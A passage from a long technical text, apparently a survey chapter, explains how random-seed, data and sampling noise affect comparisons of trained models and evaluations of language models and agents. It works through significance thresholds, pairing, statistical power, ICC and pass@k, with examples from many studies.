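The Greek-language study mentioned earlier, by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, is a recent example. For several weeks they had blamed the training data for their model's lack of improvement and built five more datasets. Then they retrained one configuration with different random seeds, and the score moved by up to 7.7 points. Nearly every effect they had measured was smaller than that, and they withdrew five written conclusions.

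The researchers predicted that training on the examples with the best-structured reasoning would raise the score by more than 2 points. A model trained on the 15,607 top-rated examples scored 69.5, and one trained on the same number of random examples scored 69.0. This experiment gives no reason to believe that selection helps, though with so much noise it doesn't show that selection is useless.

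One accuracy effect survived, a difference of 6.9 points linked to a second phase of training. It was no larger than the noise between single runs, but it was measured across 15 separately trained models. A permutation test by Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave a p-value of 0.0008. The test repeatedly shuffles the labels "with" and "without" among the models and counts how often chance produces a gap at least that large.

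Comparing results across seeds can also separate a solid claim from a weak one within the same experiment. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) studied language models trained briefly on sequences of nested brackets before any ordinary text. Earlier researchers had found that this helps and believed that the brackets teach the model something about grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with and without the bracket phase, using three seeds for each. The table gives the change due to the brackets.

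| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks (points) | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Grammar test (points) | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Error in recalling earlier text (lower is better) | −0.073 | +0.014 | −0.040 |

The gain on general benchmarks varies little across seeds, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 2.1 points. The interval for the grammar gain runs from about −1.3 to 1.8, so these runs don't establish whether brackets help or hurt grammar. A team that ran only the third seed could have reported that brackets improve grammar.

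Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the brackets instead teach the model to look up earlier parts of a text. The effect on recall also changed sign between seeds, so three runs of this configuration can't support that explanation. Their main experiments provide better evidence, because recall improved in all 12 combinations of model size and training data. If the brackets had no effect and the results were independent, that would happen by chance about once in 4,000 times. This is good evidence that recall improves, but weaker evidence that better recall causes the other gains.

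They averaged each score over six checkpoints from the second half of training. On the grammar test, using only the last checkpoint would have reversed the sign of the effect in 6 of the 12 combinations. Averaging checkpoints removes some noise within a run, but it can't replace training with other seeds, because all the checkpoints in a run come from the same seed.

### How large must a difference be?

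Suppose we run methods A and B k times each, and single runs have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B. The variance of each average is σ²/k, and the variances of independent averages add when we subtract one from the other. By the z-test, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds

z · √((σ_A² + σ_B²)/k).

Here z is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, or 1.645 for a one-sided test of whether A is better. If both methods have the same standard deviation σ, the threshold is z · σ · √(2/k), so halving it takes four times as many runs.

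The z-test assumes we know σ. With few runs, we have to estimate it from the same scores, and the estimate may be too small by chance. The t-test allows for this with a higher threshold. The last column gives the true difference that the z-test would detect 90% of the time. All values are multiples of σ and assume a two-sided test.

| Runs per method | z-test threshold | t-test threshold | Detected 90% of the time |
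|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.77 | – | 4.58 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 2.27 | 2.65 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.46 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

For the small network that Picard trained with 10,000 seeds, σ was 0.23 points, so two single runs would have to differ by more than 0.6 points. In the Greek study σ was about 4.4 points, which raises the threshold to about 12 points. The 7.7-point range that Kirouane and Petrocheilos used as their yardstick was therefore, if anything, too lenient.

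*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) shows that the choice of significance test can change the conclusion when there are only three runs per dataset. On one set of 100 development tasks, agents trained on a cleaned dataset scored 54.8, 50.2 and 54.0, and agents trained on the original scored 49.5, 45.2 and 49.2. The averages differ by 5.0 points, with a standard error of 2.0. This difference is significant under a z-test, where the threshold is 1.96 × 2.0 = 3.9 points, but not under a t-test, where the threshold is 5.5 points.

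Every run on the cleaned data beat every run on the original data. There are 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three, so this result has a 1 in 20 chance if the methods are equal. A permutation test can't give stronger evidence than that with only three runs per method. The cleaned data probably did help, but two or three more runs on each side would have made a much stronger case.

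The agents' scores on separate benchmarks overlapped. The study therefore left out one run at a time, and the gap between the averages never fell below 1.4 points. This rules out a result that depends on one lucky run, but it isn't a significance test, because several runs can score high by chance.

### Pairing the runs

Researchers can lower the threshold by giving both methods the same random choices in each pair of runs. The variance of the difference between two paired scores is

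σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B,

where ρ is the correlation between them. If σ_A = σ_B and ρ = 0.75, pairing cuts the variance to a quarter, which is worth as much as four times as many runs.

In the coding example, the differences in the order listed are 5.3, 5.0 and 4.8. If each pair shared a seed, the 95% interval for the gain would run from 4.4 to 5.7 points, whereas the unpaired interval includes zero. But two unrelated sets of three scores fall in the same order one time in six, so the close match could be a coincidence. Researchers should decide whether to pair scores before they see them.

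Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing whenever possible. Using the same split of training and test data for both methods should help most, because a test set with hard cases lowers both scores. Using the same initial weights probably helps much less, because training magnifies even tiny differences between two networks, as Jordan's experiments showed.

### How many seeds does an effect need?

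The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. If the true difference exactly equals the threshold, the measured one falls below it half the time, so the power is only 50%. For 90% power, the true difference must exceed the threshold by a further 1.28 standard errors. Solving for the number of runs per method gives the formula that Kirouane and Petrocheilos use:

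n ≥ 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ/Δ)² ≈ 21 · (σ/Δ)²,

where Δ is the true difference. A difference of one standard deviation takes 21 runs per method, and half that difference takes 84. In the Greek study, a 6.3-point effect would have needed about 11 runs per method and a 3.2-point effect about 40, more than they could afford.

These numbers depend on σ, which is hard to measure. Three runs gave an estimate of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Across that interval, the number of runs required for the 6.3-point effect ranges from 3 to about 400. A team planning a comparison should therefore estimate σ from more than three runs, or from runs of a similar pipeline.

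Some effects are so large that one run is enough. The model's typical reasoning was 1,010 words long before the Greek training and 132, 148 or 152 words afterwards, depending on the seed. Seed noise could not plausibly explain such a drop. Three runs of the same experiment can still leave other questions open.

Low power can lead researchers to treat a failure to find an effect as proof that there is none. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of agents that operate software, the most distinctive claim failed when the team repeated the experiment with five seeds. In one condition, the agent's rates of making a particular click were 0.81, 0.24, 0.86, 0.00 and 0.76, so a single run could have suggested that training worked very well or not at all. The team also decided that earlier single runs with no successes in five attempts were inconclusive.

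The other mistake is to trust the measured size of an effect that reached significance. Suppose A's true advantage is half a standard deviation and each method gets three runs. A is significantly better in only about 9% of z-tests. In those cases the measured difference averages two standard deviations, four times the true value, because a difference must be much larger than the true one to reach significance. Large gains from small experiments therefore tend to shrink when the experiment is repeated.

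### Where the variance comes from

Bouthillier and colleagues measured several sources of variance in five tasks: classifying small photos, outlining objects in images, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. They changed one source at a time while holding the rest fixed, with 200 runs for each source. For hyperparameters, they repeated the entire search 20 times, with up to 200 trials per search.

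The largest source of variance was the choice of data. The researchers measured it by drawing each training set at random from the full dataset, with replacement, and testing the model on examples left out of the draw. Varying the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance. Varying the order of the examples and repeating the hyperparameter search each produced about as much as varying the weights. These contributions don't simply add up, because the sources interact.

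The size of the test set explained most of the variance due to data. The observed spread was close to √(a(1 − a)/n), the usual standard error of an accuracy a on n cases. Many gains between successive published records were about as large as the total noise, so some of those records may have been due to luck.

### Why varying only the initial weights helps little

Researchers who report several seeds often change only the initial weights and keep the same data split and hyperparameters. The average over these runs is less reliable than it would be if the split and hyperparameters varied too.

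The variance of a sum of k scores contains k variances v and, if each pair of runs has correlation ρ, also k(k − 1) covariances ρv. Dividing the total by k² gives the formula mentioned earlier for the variance of the average:

v/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρv.

The second term comes from what the runs share. Suppose that each score is a fixed true mean plus a shared part with variance s², due to the data split and hyperparameters, and a separate part with variance u², due to the initial weights. Then v = s² + u² and ρ = s²/(s² + u²), and the formula simplifies to

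s² + u²/k.

Adding runs that vary only the weights reduces only the contribution of u². If the fixed split happens to favour method A, it favours A in every run. If we redraw everything for each run, the variance of the average over k runs is (s² + u²)/k, which approaches zero as k grows. When s² = u², even an unlimited number of runs that vary only the weights gives an estimate no more precise than two fully independent runs.

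The spread between such runs also doesn't reveal the error they share, because it reflects only u². The error bars therefore get narrower while the shared error stays the same.

This is close to what Bouthillier and colleagues observed. They compared each shortcut with an ideal procedure that redraws everything and repeats the hyperparameter search for every run. Varying only the initial weights levelled off at the precision of two ideal runs, even on the task where it worked best. Varying only the data matched the precision of 2 to 10 ideal runs, depending on the task, and varying everything except the hyperparameters matched that of 2 to 100.

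The last option is their main recommendation. A hundred runs took 1,070 hours with the ideal procedure and 21 hours with one shared hyperparameter search, a 51-fold reduction. Varying everything else takes no more compute than varying only the weights, so there is little reason not to do it.

The two procedures aren't equally precise, however. An ideal run takes 10.7 hours, so about two of them fit into the 21 hours the faster procedure needs. On some tasks, the faster procedure's average never becomes more precise than the average of two ideal runs, so using it to estimate the average saves no time. It saves the full factor of 51 only where its average is as precise as that of 100 ideal runs. Its hundred scores still show the spread far better than two scores could.

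### The probability of outperforming

A significant difference can still be trivial, because with enough runs a test detects any difference at all. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore ask how often a run of A beats a run of B. Their rule has four steps:

1. Run both methods k times, in pairs that share as many random choices as possible.
2. Count the share of pairs in which A scores higher. This estimates P(A > B), which is 0.5 for equally good methods.
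3. Redraw the pairs at random with replacement many times, and take the middle 95% of the resulting shares as a confidence interval.
4. Conclude that A is better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

The first condition in step 4 rules out chance, and the second rejects differences that are clearly too small to matter. If A wins 20 of 29 pairs, its share is 69% and the interval runs from about 52% to 86%, so A passes. Passing means the data are consistent with A winning three quarters of the time, but it doesn't establish that A does.

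"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" uses a threshold of 0.75 for P(A > B), the probability that a run of method A scores higher than a run of method B, because that value separated published improvements from noise reasonably well in its five tasks. If the scores are normally distributed with equal standard deviation σ and the runs are unpaired, P(A > B) is Φ(Δ/(σ√2)), where Δ is the difference in mean scores and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so 0.75 corresponds to a difference of 0.95σ. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power requires 29 runs per method to detect a probability of 0.75, and more than 700 to detect a probability of 0.55.

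They compared this rule with two common ones in a simulation based on their measured variances. Under the common rules, A counts as better if it leads by about 2σ, the average size of a published improvement. One rule applies this threshold to single runs and the other to averages of 50 runs. A miss means failing to recognise a method whose true probability of outperforming is above 0.75.

| Rule | False alarms | Misses |
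|---|---|---|
| One run per method | about 10% | about 75% |
| Averages of 50 runs | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

Averaging 50 runs leads to more misses than using one because the threshold is fixed. With 50 runs, a lead of 0.4σ is significant, but the rule still requires 2σ. A single run sometimes exceeds 2σ by luck, which an average of 50 almost never does. Bouthillier and colleagues accept that a t-test would avoid this problem, since it adjusts the threshold to the noise and the number of runs. The table is therefore a strong argument against fixed thresholds, but not against the t-test.

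The 0.75 threshold also measures a gain relative to the noise, not to what users need. In a very stable pipeline, 0.95σ might be 0.2 percentage points, which few users would notice, while in an unstable one a gain of several points could still miss the threshold. A report should therefore give the difference in points next to the probability.

### A few runs on many tasks

In reinforcement learning, researchers often compare methods on dozens of games with only three to five runs per game. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, proposed a way to combine the scores. They first put each game's scores on a common scale, for example with 0 for random play and 1 for human play. The mean over all games can then depend mostly on one or two games where a method scores many times the human level. With 26 games, the median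 depends only on the average scores of the middle two, so a method could fail completely on nearly half of the games without affecting it.

The interquartile mean is an alternative to the mean and the median. It pools the scores from all runs of all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With 26 games and five runs each, it averages about 65 of the 130 scores. It is less sensitive to extremes than the mean, and it varies less from one set of runs to another than the median does.

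The confidence interval comes from a stratified bootstrap, which redraws the runs of each game separately, with replacement, and recomputes the interquartile mean. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Redrawing within each game keeps the mix of games fixed, so the interval describes what would happen if someone repeated the runs on the same games, not how the method would do on new ones.

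Pooling makes a few runs per game usable, since chance errors on different games partly cancel. But the bootstrap only redraws from existing runs, and the redrawn samples vary less than new runs would. With three runs per game, it therefore understates the standard error of an ordinary mean by about 18% on average. When Agarwal and colleagues applied the method to a benchmark of 26 Atari games, with 100 runs per game, they found substantial discrepancies between their conclusions and those based on single summary scores.

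The interquartile mean can also hide failures. If 80 runs score 800 and 20 runs score 0, the mean is 640 but the interquartile mean is 800, because it excludes the lowest quarter of runs, which contains all the failures. For methods that sometimes fail to learn, researchers should report the failure rate alongside the interquartile mean.

### Do repeated seeds answer the right question?

Bethard's objection, introduced earlier, applies to many of these comparisons. He argues that people usually want to find either the best model or the better family of methods, and that varying only the seed does neither. In his view, a developer looking for the best model should treat the seed as another hyperparameter and keep the run that scores best on validation data, while a researcher comparing families of methods should vary the other hyperparameters too. More than half of the 85 language-processing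 papers he sampled used seeds in ways he considers risky, either fixing one seed or varying only the seed in a comparison.

He is right that an average over seeds doesn't identify the best model. Suppose method A averages 80 with a standard deviation of 1, and method B averages 79.5 with a standard deviation of 3. The best of ten runs will typically score about 81.5 for A and 84.1 for B. A developer who can train ten models and keep one should choose B if the spread reflects real differences between models. Jordan found that it mostly doesn't for stable image classifiers, where most of the variance between seeds is noise from the test set.

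The measurements by Bouthillier and colleagues also support him on families of methods. Hyperparameter searches added about as much variance as initial weights, so error bars based on seeds alone omit a comparable source of variance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned methods equally and showed that differences in tuning can change a conclusion.

But repeated seeds do answer a third question, whether a particular change to a fixed recipe helps on average. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this for the bracket phase. They kept the learning rate and every other setting the same, and the gain of nearly two points held for all three seeds. That supports a claim about the bracket phase under those settings. We would need further runs with other learning rates to show that the gain doesn't depend on a learning rate that happens to suit models trained with brackets. Such an experiment is still useful,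 though Bethard's objection limits what we can conclude from it.

### When thousands of changes compete

These rules matter more when AI agents propose changes to training code, test each one and keep whatever scores higher. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) studies public contests of this kind, in which each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next. A change that does nothing passes half the time if the check compares one new run with one old run. In the paper's own test on a small language model, a change that only renamed a variable passed 8 times out of 20.

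Requiring a minimum lead helps, but a small lead isn't enough. If noise is normally distributed, a check that requires a lead of 1.5 standard deviations of a single run still passes about one useless change in seven. An agent that tries 100 useless changes will therefore find about 14 apparent improvements.

*PACE* (2026) describes an agent that kept every change to its own instructions or tools that seemed to improve its results. The noise came from randomly sampled answers, not from training. The agent accepted 13 to 21 changes per run on average, and a check without random sampling found that 72–100% of them were false improvements. The smallest model's true accuracy fell by 4.9 points. With any of three statistical tests, the agent accepted fewer than one change per run. Accuracy then stayed at its starting level, so the experiment shows that the tests block false gains but doesn't show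 whether they let real ones through.

Rerunning only the doubtful cases saves compute. The system in *AutoScientists* (2026) immediately accepts a gain above two standard deviations. It reruns a smaller gain with a second seed and accepts it only if both runs beat the current best. If the current best's recorded score equals its true average, the rule accepts a useless change 26% of the time (2% after one run and 24% after two). This is roughly half the error rate of a one-run check, but still far too high for a system that tests hundreds of ideas.

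The measured gains of accepted changes are also too large on average, for the same reason that significant results in small experiments are. Zanolini and Le simulated a series of changes and added up the gains measured in the runs used to accept them, which came to 6,974 units, while the true improvement was 3,194. They recommend measuring each accepted change again on runs that weren't used to select it.

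*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) builds a check for seed noise into the search. The system first measures the noise, and after the search it reruns the few best configurations on new seeds. It credits an improvement only if the gain exceeds the noise by a set margin and the configuration meets the task's constraints on every seed. It then removes the agent's edits one at a time to find which ones the gain depends on.

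## How noisy is the score of a finished language model or agent?

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but its score can still change between evaluations. The seed now controls which answers the model samples, so repeating the evaluation can't measure variance between training runs. The temperature setting controls how random the sampling is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next token, and higher values make it pick less likely tokens more often.

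### Data noise and prediction noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts. Suppose a model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, and p is the average of these probabilities. If we draw a question at random, sample one answer and score it 1 or 0, the variance of the result is p(1 − p). This is the sum of

- the data variance, which is the average of (pᵢ − p)² and comes from differences in difficulty between questions
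- the prediction variance, which is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and comes from different answers to the same question.

The data variance equals the average of pᵢ² minus p², and the prediction variance equals p minus the average of pᵢ². When we add them, the average of pᵢ² cancels and leaves p − p², which is p(1 − p).

Take two models with 50% accuracy. One always gets the same half of the questions right, so all its variance is data variance. The other has an even chance on every question, so all its variance is prediction variance. With one answer to each of N questions, both scores have the same standard error, √(0.25/N). If each model answers every question K times and we average the results, the variance of the score is

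(data variance + prediction variance/K)/N.

Asking each question K times doesn't reduce the standard error for the model that always gets the same half right, but it divides the other model's standard error by √K. Adding more questions reduces the standard error for both models.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Evaluators can pair finished models by question, much as researchers pair training runs by seed. For models A and B, the variance of the difference on one question is then

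Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive if both models tend to score low on the same questions. Pairing cancels only the variance from this shared difficulty. The models sample their answers independently, so their prediction variances still add.

Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems from 2021. At 50% accuracy, one model's standard error is √(0.25/164), or 3.9 points. The unpaired difference between two such models has a standard error √2 times as large, or 5.5 points, so it must exceed about 11 points (1.96 × 5.5) to be significant.

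| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Wang found that success probabilities on many tests roughly follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, in which most questions have a probability near 0 or 1. For this distribution, the data variance and the prediction variance are equal. Averaging many answers removes the prediction variance, and pairing two models with the same success probabilities removes the data variance. Either step alone halves the total variance, which reduces the noise from 11 points to 8. Doing both would remove all the noise if the models had identical probabilities, but real models differ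 somewhat, so 2 to 4 points remain.

Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models. For two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point, the standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between these versions from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5.

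### Tests with thirty questions

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine small reasoning models with 20 seeds each in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. One of their tests, the US mathematics contest AIME 2024, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Another, AMC 2023, has 40 questions worth 2.5 percentage points each.

The paper reports standard deviations across seeds of 5 to 15 points, but these figures are almost certainly ranges from the worst run to the best. If a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation of its score can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. In the paper's results table, the largest standard deviation is about 9 points, and most of those for AIME 2024 are between 3 and 7. The best and worst of 20 runs typically differ by about 3.7 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 4 points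 is enough to produce a 15-point range.

Running more seeds doesn't reduce the noise that comes from the choice of questions. The smallest DeepSeek-R1-Distill model averaged 28.7% on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten runs. The total standard error of one run is √(0.287 × 0.713/30), or 8.3 points, so the choice of questions contributes √(8.3² − 4.8²), or 6.7 points. Even with unlimited seeds, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy on similar questions would extend about 13 points either side of its average.

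Repeated runs still changed several conclusions. The Open-RS developers, who trained a set of models further from this one, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. Over ten seeds, the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, not significantly better than the original model's 28.7%. DeepScaleR, also trained further from the original, averaged 37.0%, a gain of 3.2 standard errors. It also led by 8 points on the 2025 contest, so its advantage probably doesn't depend on a lucky set of questions.

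### Agents vary too

An agent is a language model inside a program, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands and see the results. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) combined three models with two scaffolds to make six agents. They tested them on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, each of which asks for a fix to a real software issue. Each agent attempted every task ten times at its usual temperature and ten times at temperature zero, for 60,000 attempts in total.

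The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and temperature, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. If each agent is run only once, a lead of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. This calculation accounts for prediction noise on the same 500 tasks, but not for the variation that comes from choosing different tasks.

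Newer systems show variation of a similar size. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, reports standard deviations of 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6 over three runs. Scoring can cause some of this variation. When a language model judged the same recorded attempts three times, its scores had standard deviations of 0.8 to 0.95 points.

The noise also depends on the size of the test. For the Arabic-centred models in *Jais 3* (2026), almost 90% of results varied by less than a point between runs, but on one test with 100 questions the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points.

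### Why does temperature zero not remove the variation?

In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, none of the six agents had a lower standard deviation at temperature zero. Some had a higher one, but ten runs are too few to show that temperature zero increases the variation.

The cause is the same rounding that can make training runs with a fixed seed differ. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size and type of hardware can change the order in which it adds numbers, which can change the last digits of each token's score. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one the model picks. The model then continues from a different text, so all its later choices can change too. Agents are especially prone to this because they produce long texts and because one different command can return different information.

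One task asked for a change to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. Two runs of the same agent at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run wrote that it would "search" for the class and the other that it would "check" the source code. The first run went straight to the file it expected, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

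Setting the temperature to zero moved the median position at which two runs of one agent first differed from token 5 to token 56, which is still very early in a long attempt. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent solved, from 31.4% at its usual temperature to 20.4%. An evaluator who wants to measure performance in normal use should therefore keep the usual temperature and repeat the runs.

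### Does an agent fail on the same tasks each time?

An agent with a 50% score may solve the same half of the tasks every time or a different half in each run. The intraclass correlation (ICC) distinguishes these cases:

ICC = data variance/(data variance + prediction variance).

It is 1 if the agent always solves or always fails each task, and 0 if it has the same chance of success on every task.

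Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the intraclass correlation (ICC) on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, with 64 attempts at each question. On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o with web search had an accuracy of 6.6% and an ICC of 0.30, while GPT-5 with web search had 44.2% and 0.63. They conclude that GPT-5 is both more capable and more consistent, and they advise trusting an accuracy gain only if the ICC also rises.

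That advice is too strict, because the ICC also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. Their figures imply a prediction variance of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's success on a given question varied more. GPT-4o was more predictable because it nearly always failed. An agent that improves from 50% to 90% on every task has an ICC of 0 both before and after, so the ICC does not reflect the gain. The prediction variance should therefore appear next to the ICC, as Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend.

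The ICC is easy to overestimate from a few attempts, because lucky and unlucky streaks look like differences in difficulty. With two attempts per question, the estimate for GPT-4o on the hardest questions was 0.43 instead of 0.30. Wang's method corrects for this by subtracting luck's expected contribution from the data variance.

### One success in k tries, or k successes in a row

Two common measures describe repeated attempts at a task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

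pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If each of five independent attempts has an 80% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@5) is 99.97%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 33%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run automatic tests on several attempts and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a company whose agent handles refunds with nobody checking.

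Allowing more attempts per question can reverse a ranking. In an example from Wang, model A has a 10% chance of solving each question on any attempt, while model B always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. B does far better on a single attempt, but with a reliable checker and enough attempts, A eventually solves every question while B still solves only half.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, point out that evaluators must compute these measures for each task and then average them. Applying the formulas to the overall success rate gives the wrong answer when tasks differ in difficulty. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt. If every task had that success rate, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The actual figures were 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent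 solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

Raising the success rate from a few attempts to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, because an overestimate of the rate raises the result more than an equal underestimate lowers it. If an agent solves a task in 8 of 10 attempts, this method estimates pass^5 as 0.8⁵, or 33%. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of five attempts that contain only successes, which here is 56/252, or 22%. For c successes in N attempts, the formula is C(c, k)/C(N, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k).

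Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training with reinforcement learning, on 507 business tasks from the Thinkingbox benchmark. The average success rate rose in all five business scenarios, by 3.9 points in retail and 14.5 in banking support. The difference in pass@5 was not significant and pass@20 hardly changed, but pass^k improved more noticeably. The training seems mainly to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. The observed success rate still fell on 28 of the 104 banking tasks, which the average does not show.

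### Repeated attempts are not new tasks

Milletarì and Kundu's framework has three levels: scenarios such as retail or banking, tasks within a scenario, and attempts at a task. The variance formula for averaged answers also applies to tasks and attempts, so more attempts reduce only the prediction noise. The same calculation works one level up, with scenarios in place of tasks.

A common mistake is to pool all the attempts and treat them as independent. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the average was 48%. Its correct standard error was 7.3 points, but pooling the 400 attempts gave 2.5.

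The standard errors they report for the gains in their Thinkingbox results, 0.8 to 1.2 points, match what prediction noise alone would produce with 20 attempts per task, so they apply only to these 507 tasks and not to similar tasks outside the benchmark. The banking gain is large enough to hold for new tasks too, because it exceeds three standard errors even in an unpaired comparison. The retail gain is less certain to hold for them.

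Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect of pooling on 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. Pooled intervals were about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide as they should be for the same 99. For new problems, the standard error is too small by a factor of

√(1 + (R − 1)·ICC),

where R is the number of attempts per problem. The median ICC was 0.74, which gives a factor of 2.0. With correct intervals, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking.

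Zhou and colleagues also found that even unlimited repetition would narrow a model's interval by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. On about 80% of problems, all five attempts had the same result. Wang found that averaging helps a lot when comparing pairs of models, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured the precision of one model's score, at a low temperature of 0.3.

With an ICC of 0.74, prediction noise makes up only 26% of the variance of one model's score. If two such models have success probabilities that correlate at 0.9 across problems, comparing them problem by problem removes most of the data variance, and prediction noise makes up about 77% of what is left. Averaging many attempts per problem could therefore halve the standard error of the difference.

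When the total number of attempts is fixed, adding questions makes a single model's score more precise than repeating the same ones. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that when the data variance is five times the prediction variance, 100 questions with four attempts each give a 68% smaller standard error than 10 questions with 40 attempts each. Repetition makes more sense when good questions are expensive to write. Two or three attempts per question are also worthwhile because a single attempt can't separate data variance from prediction variance.

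Questions can be related, just as attempts can. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) draws tests from GSM-Symbolic, whose arithmetic problems are generated from templates. For tests of 100 questions made from only 10 templates, the usual standard error was 3.4 points, but the standard deviation of scores across such tests was 9.2 points. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 54% of the time.

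### Can seeds alone supply the error bars?

Many reports base their error bars on the spread between runs with different seeds. Every run uses the same questions, so these error bars omit data noise. Wang calls this practice incorrect and cites Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, as an example. Suppose model A always gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B always gets 52. Seed-based error bars would have zero width, yet another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

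Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) make the same argument with measurements in *VANTAGE-Bench*, a benchmark of how well models understand footage from sources such as traffic and warehouse cameras. They ran one model three times at temperature zero, and the standard deviation of its scores was below 0.5 points on all five tasks they measured. On one task with 163 test cases, it was 0.31 points, while the 95% interval from resampling the cases extended 7.6 points either side of the score. That interval corresponds to a standard error of 3.9 points, about 12 times the standard deviation between seeds. They treat the seed results as evidence that the scores are reproducible, not as a basis for comparing models.

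They recommend the resampled intervals for comparing models, but each interval is for a single model. A paired interval for the difference between two models would usually be narrower, because both are tested on the same cases.

Seed-based error bars are right when only the benchmark's own questions matter. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) gives two examples, reporting a result on a published benchmark and auditing a fixed bank of questions. Wang also accepts such cases, including a driving test whose questions are public. A company that checks whether an update has broken any of its 200 standard tasks doesn't need to allow for other tasks. NIST makes the same distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The dispute is mostly about how people use scores, and most readers of a leaderboard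 want to know how a model will do on their own questions.

Even for new questions, omitting data noise does little harm when prediction noise is much larger. In Wang's comparison of two versions of a coding model, the standard error from data noise was a sixth of that from prediction noise, so with one run per version a seed-based standard error is only about 1% too small. Averaging 36 runs reduces prediction noise to the same size as data noise, which makes the true standard error 1.4 times the seed-based one. With more runs, the seed-based error bars keep shrinking towards zero, but the data noise remains. Omitting data noise therefore matters most when seed-based error bars are narrowest, as they are after averaging many runs or at temperature zero on short answers.

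Running more seeds or adding more questions does not show how much a score depends on the choice of prompt or judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses simulations to show that ordinary confidence intervals therefore become less reliable as a test grows, because they narrow around a score that would have been different with another prompt. Hardware may also matter. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computer clusters and found that its average score on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points, though seed noise alone could explain about half of that. To measure these effects, evaluators have to repeat the test with other prompts, judges and machines.

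## Do models that differ only in their seed fail in the same places?

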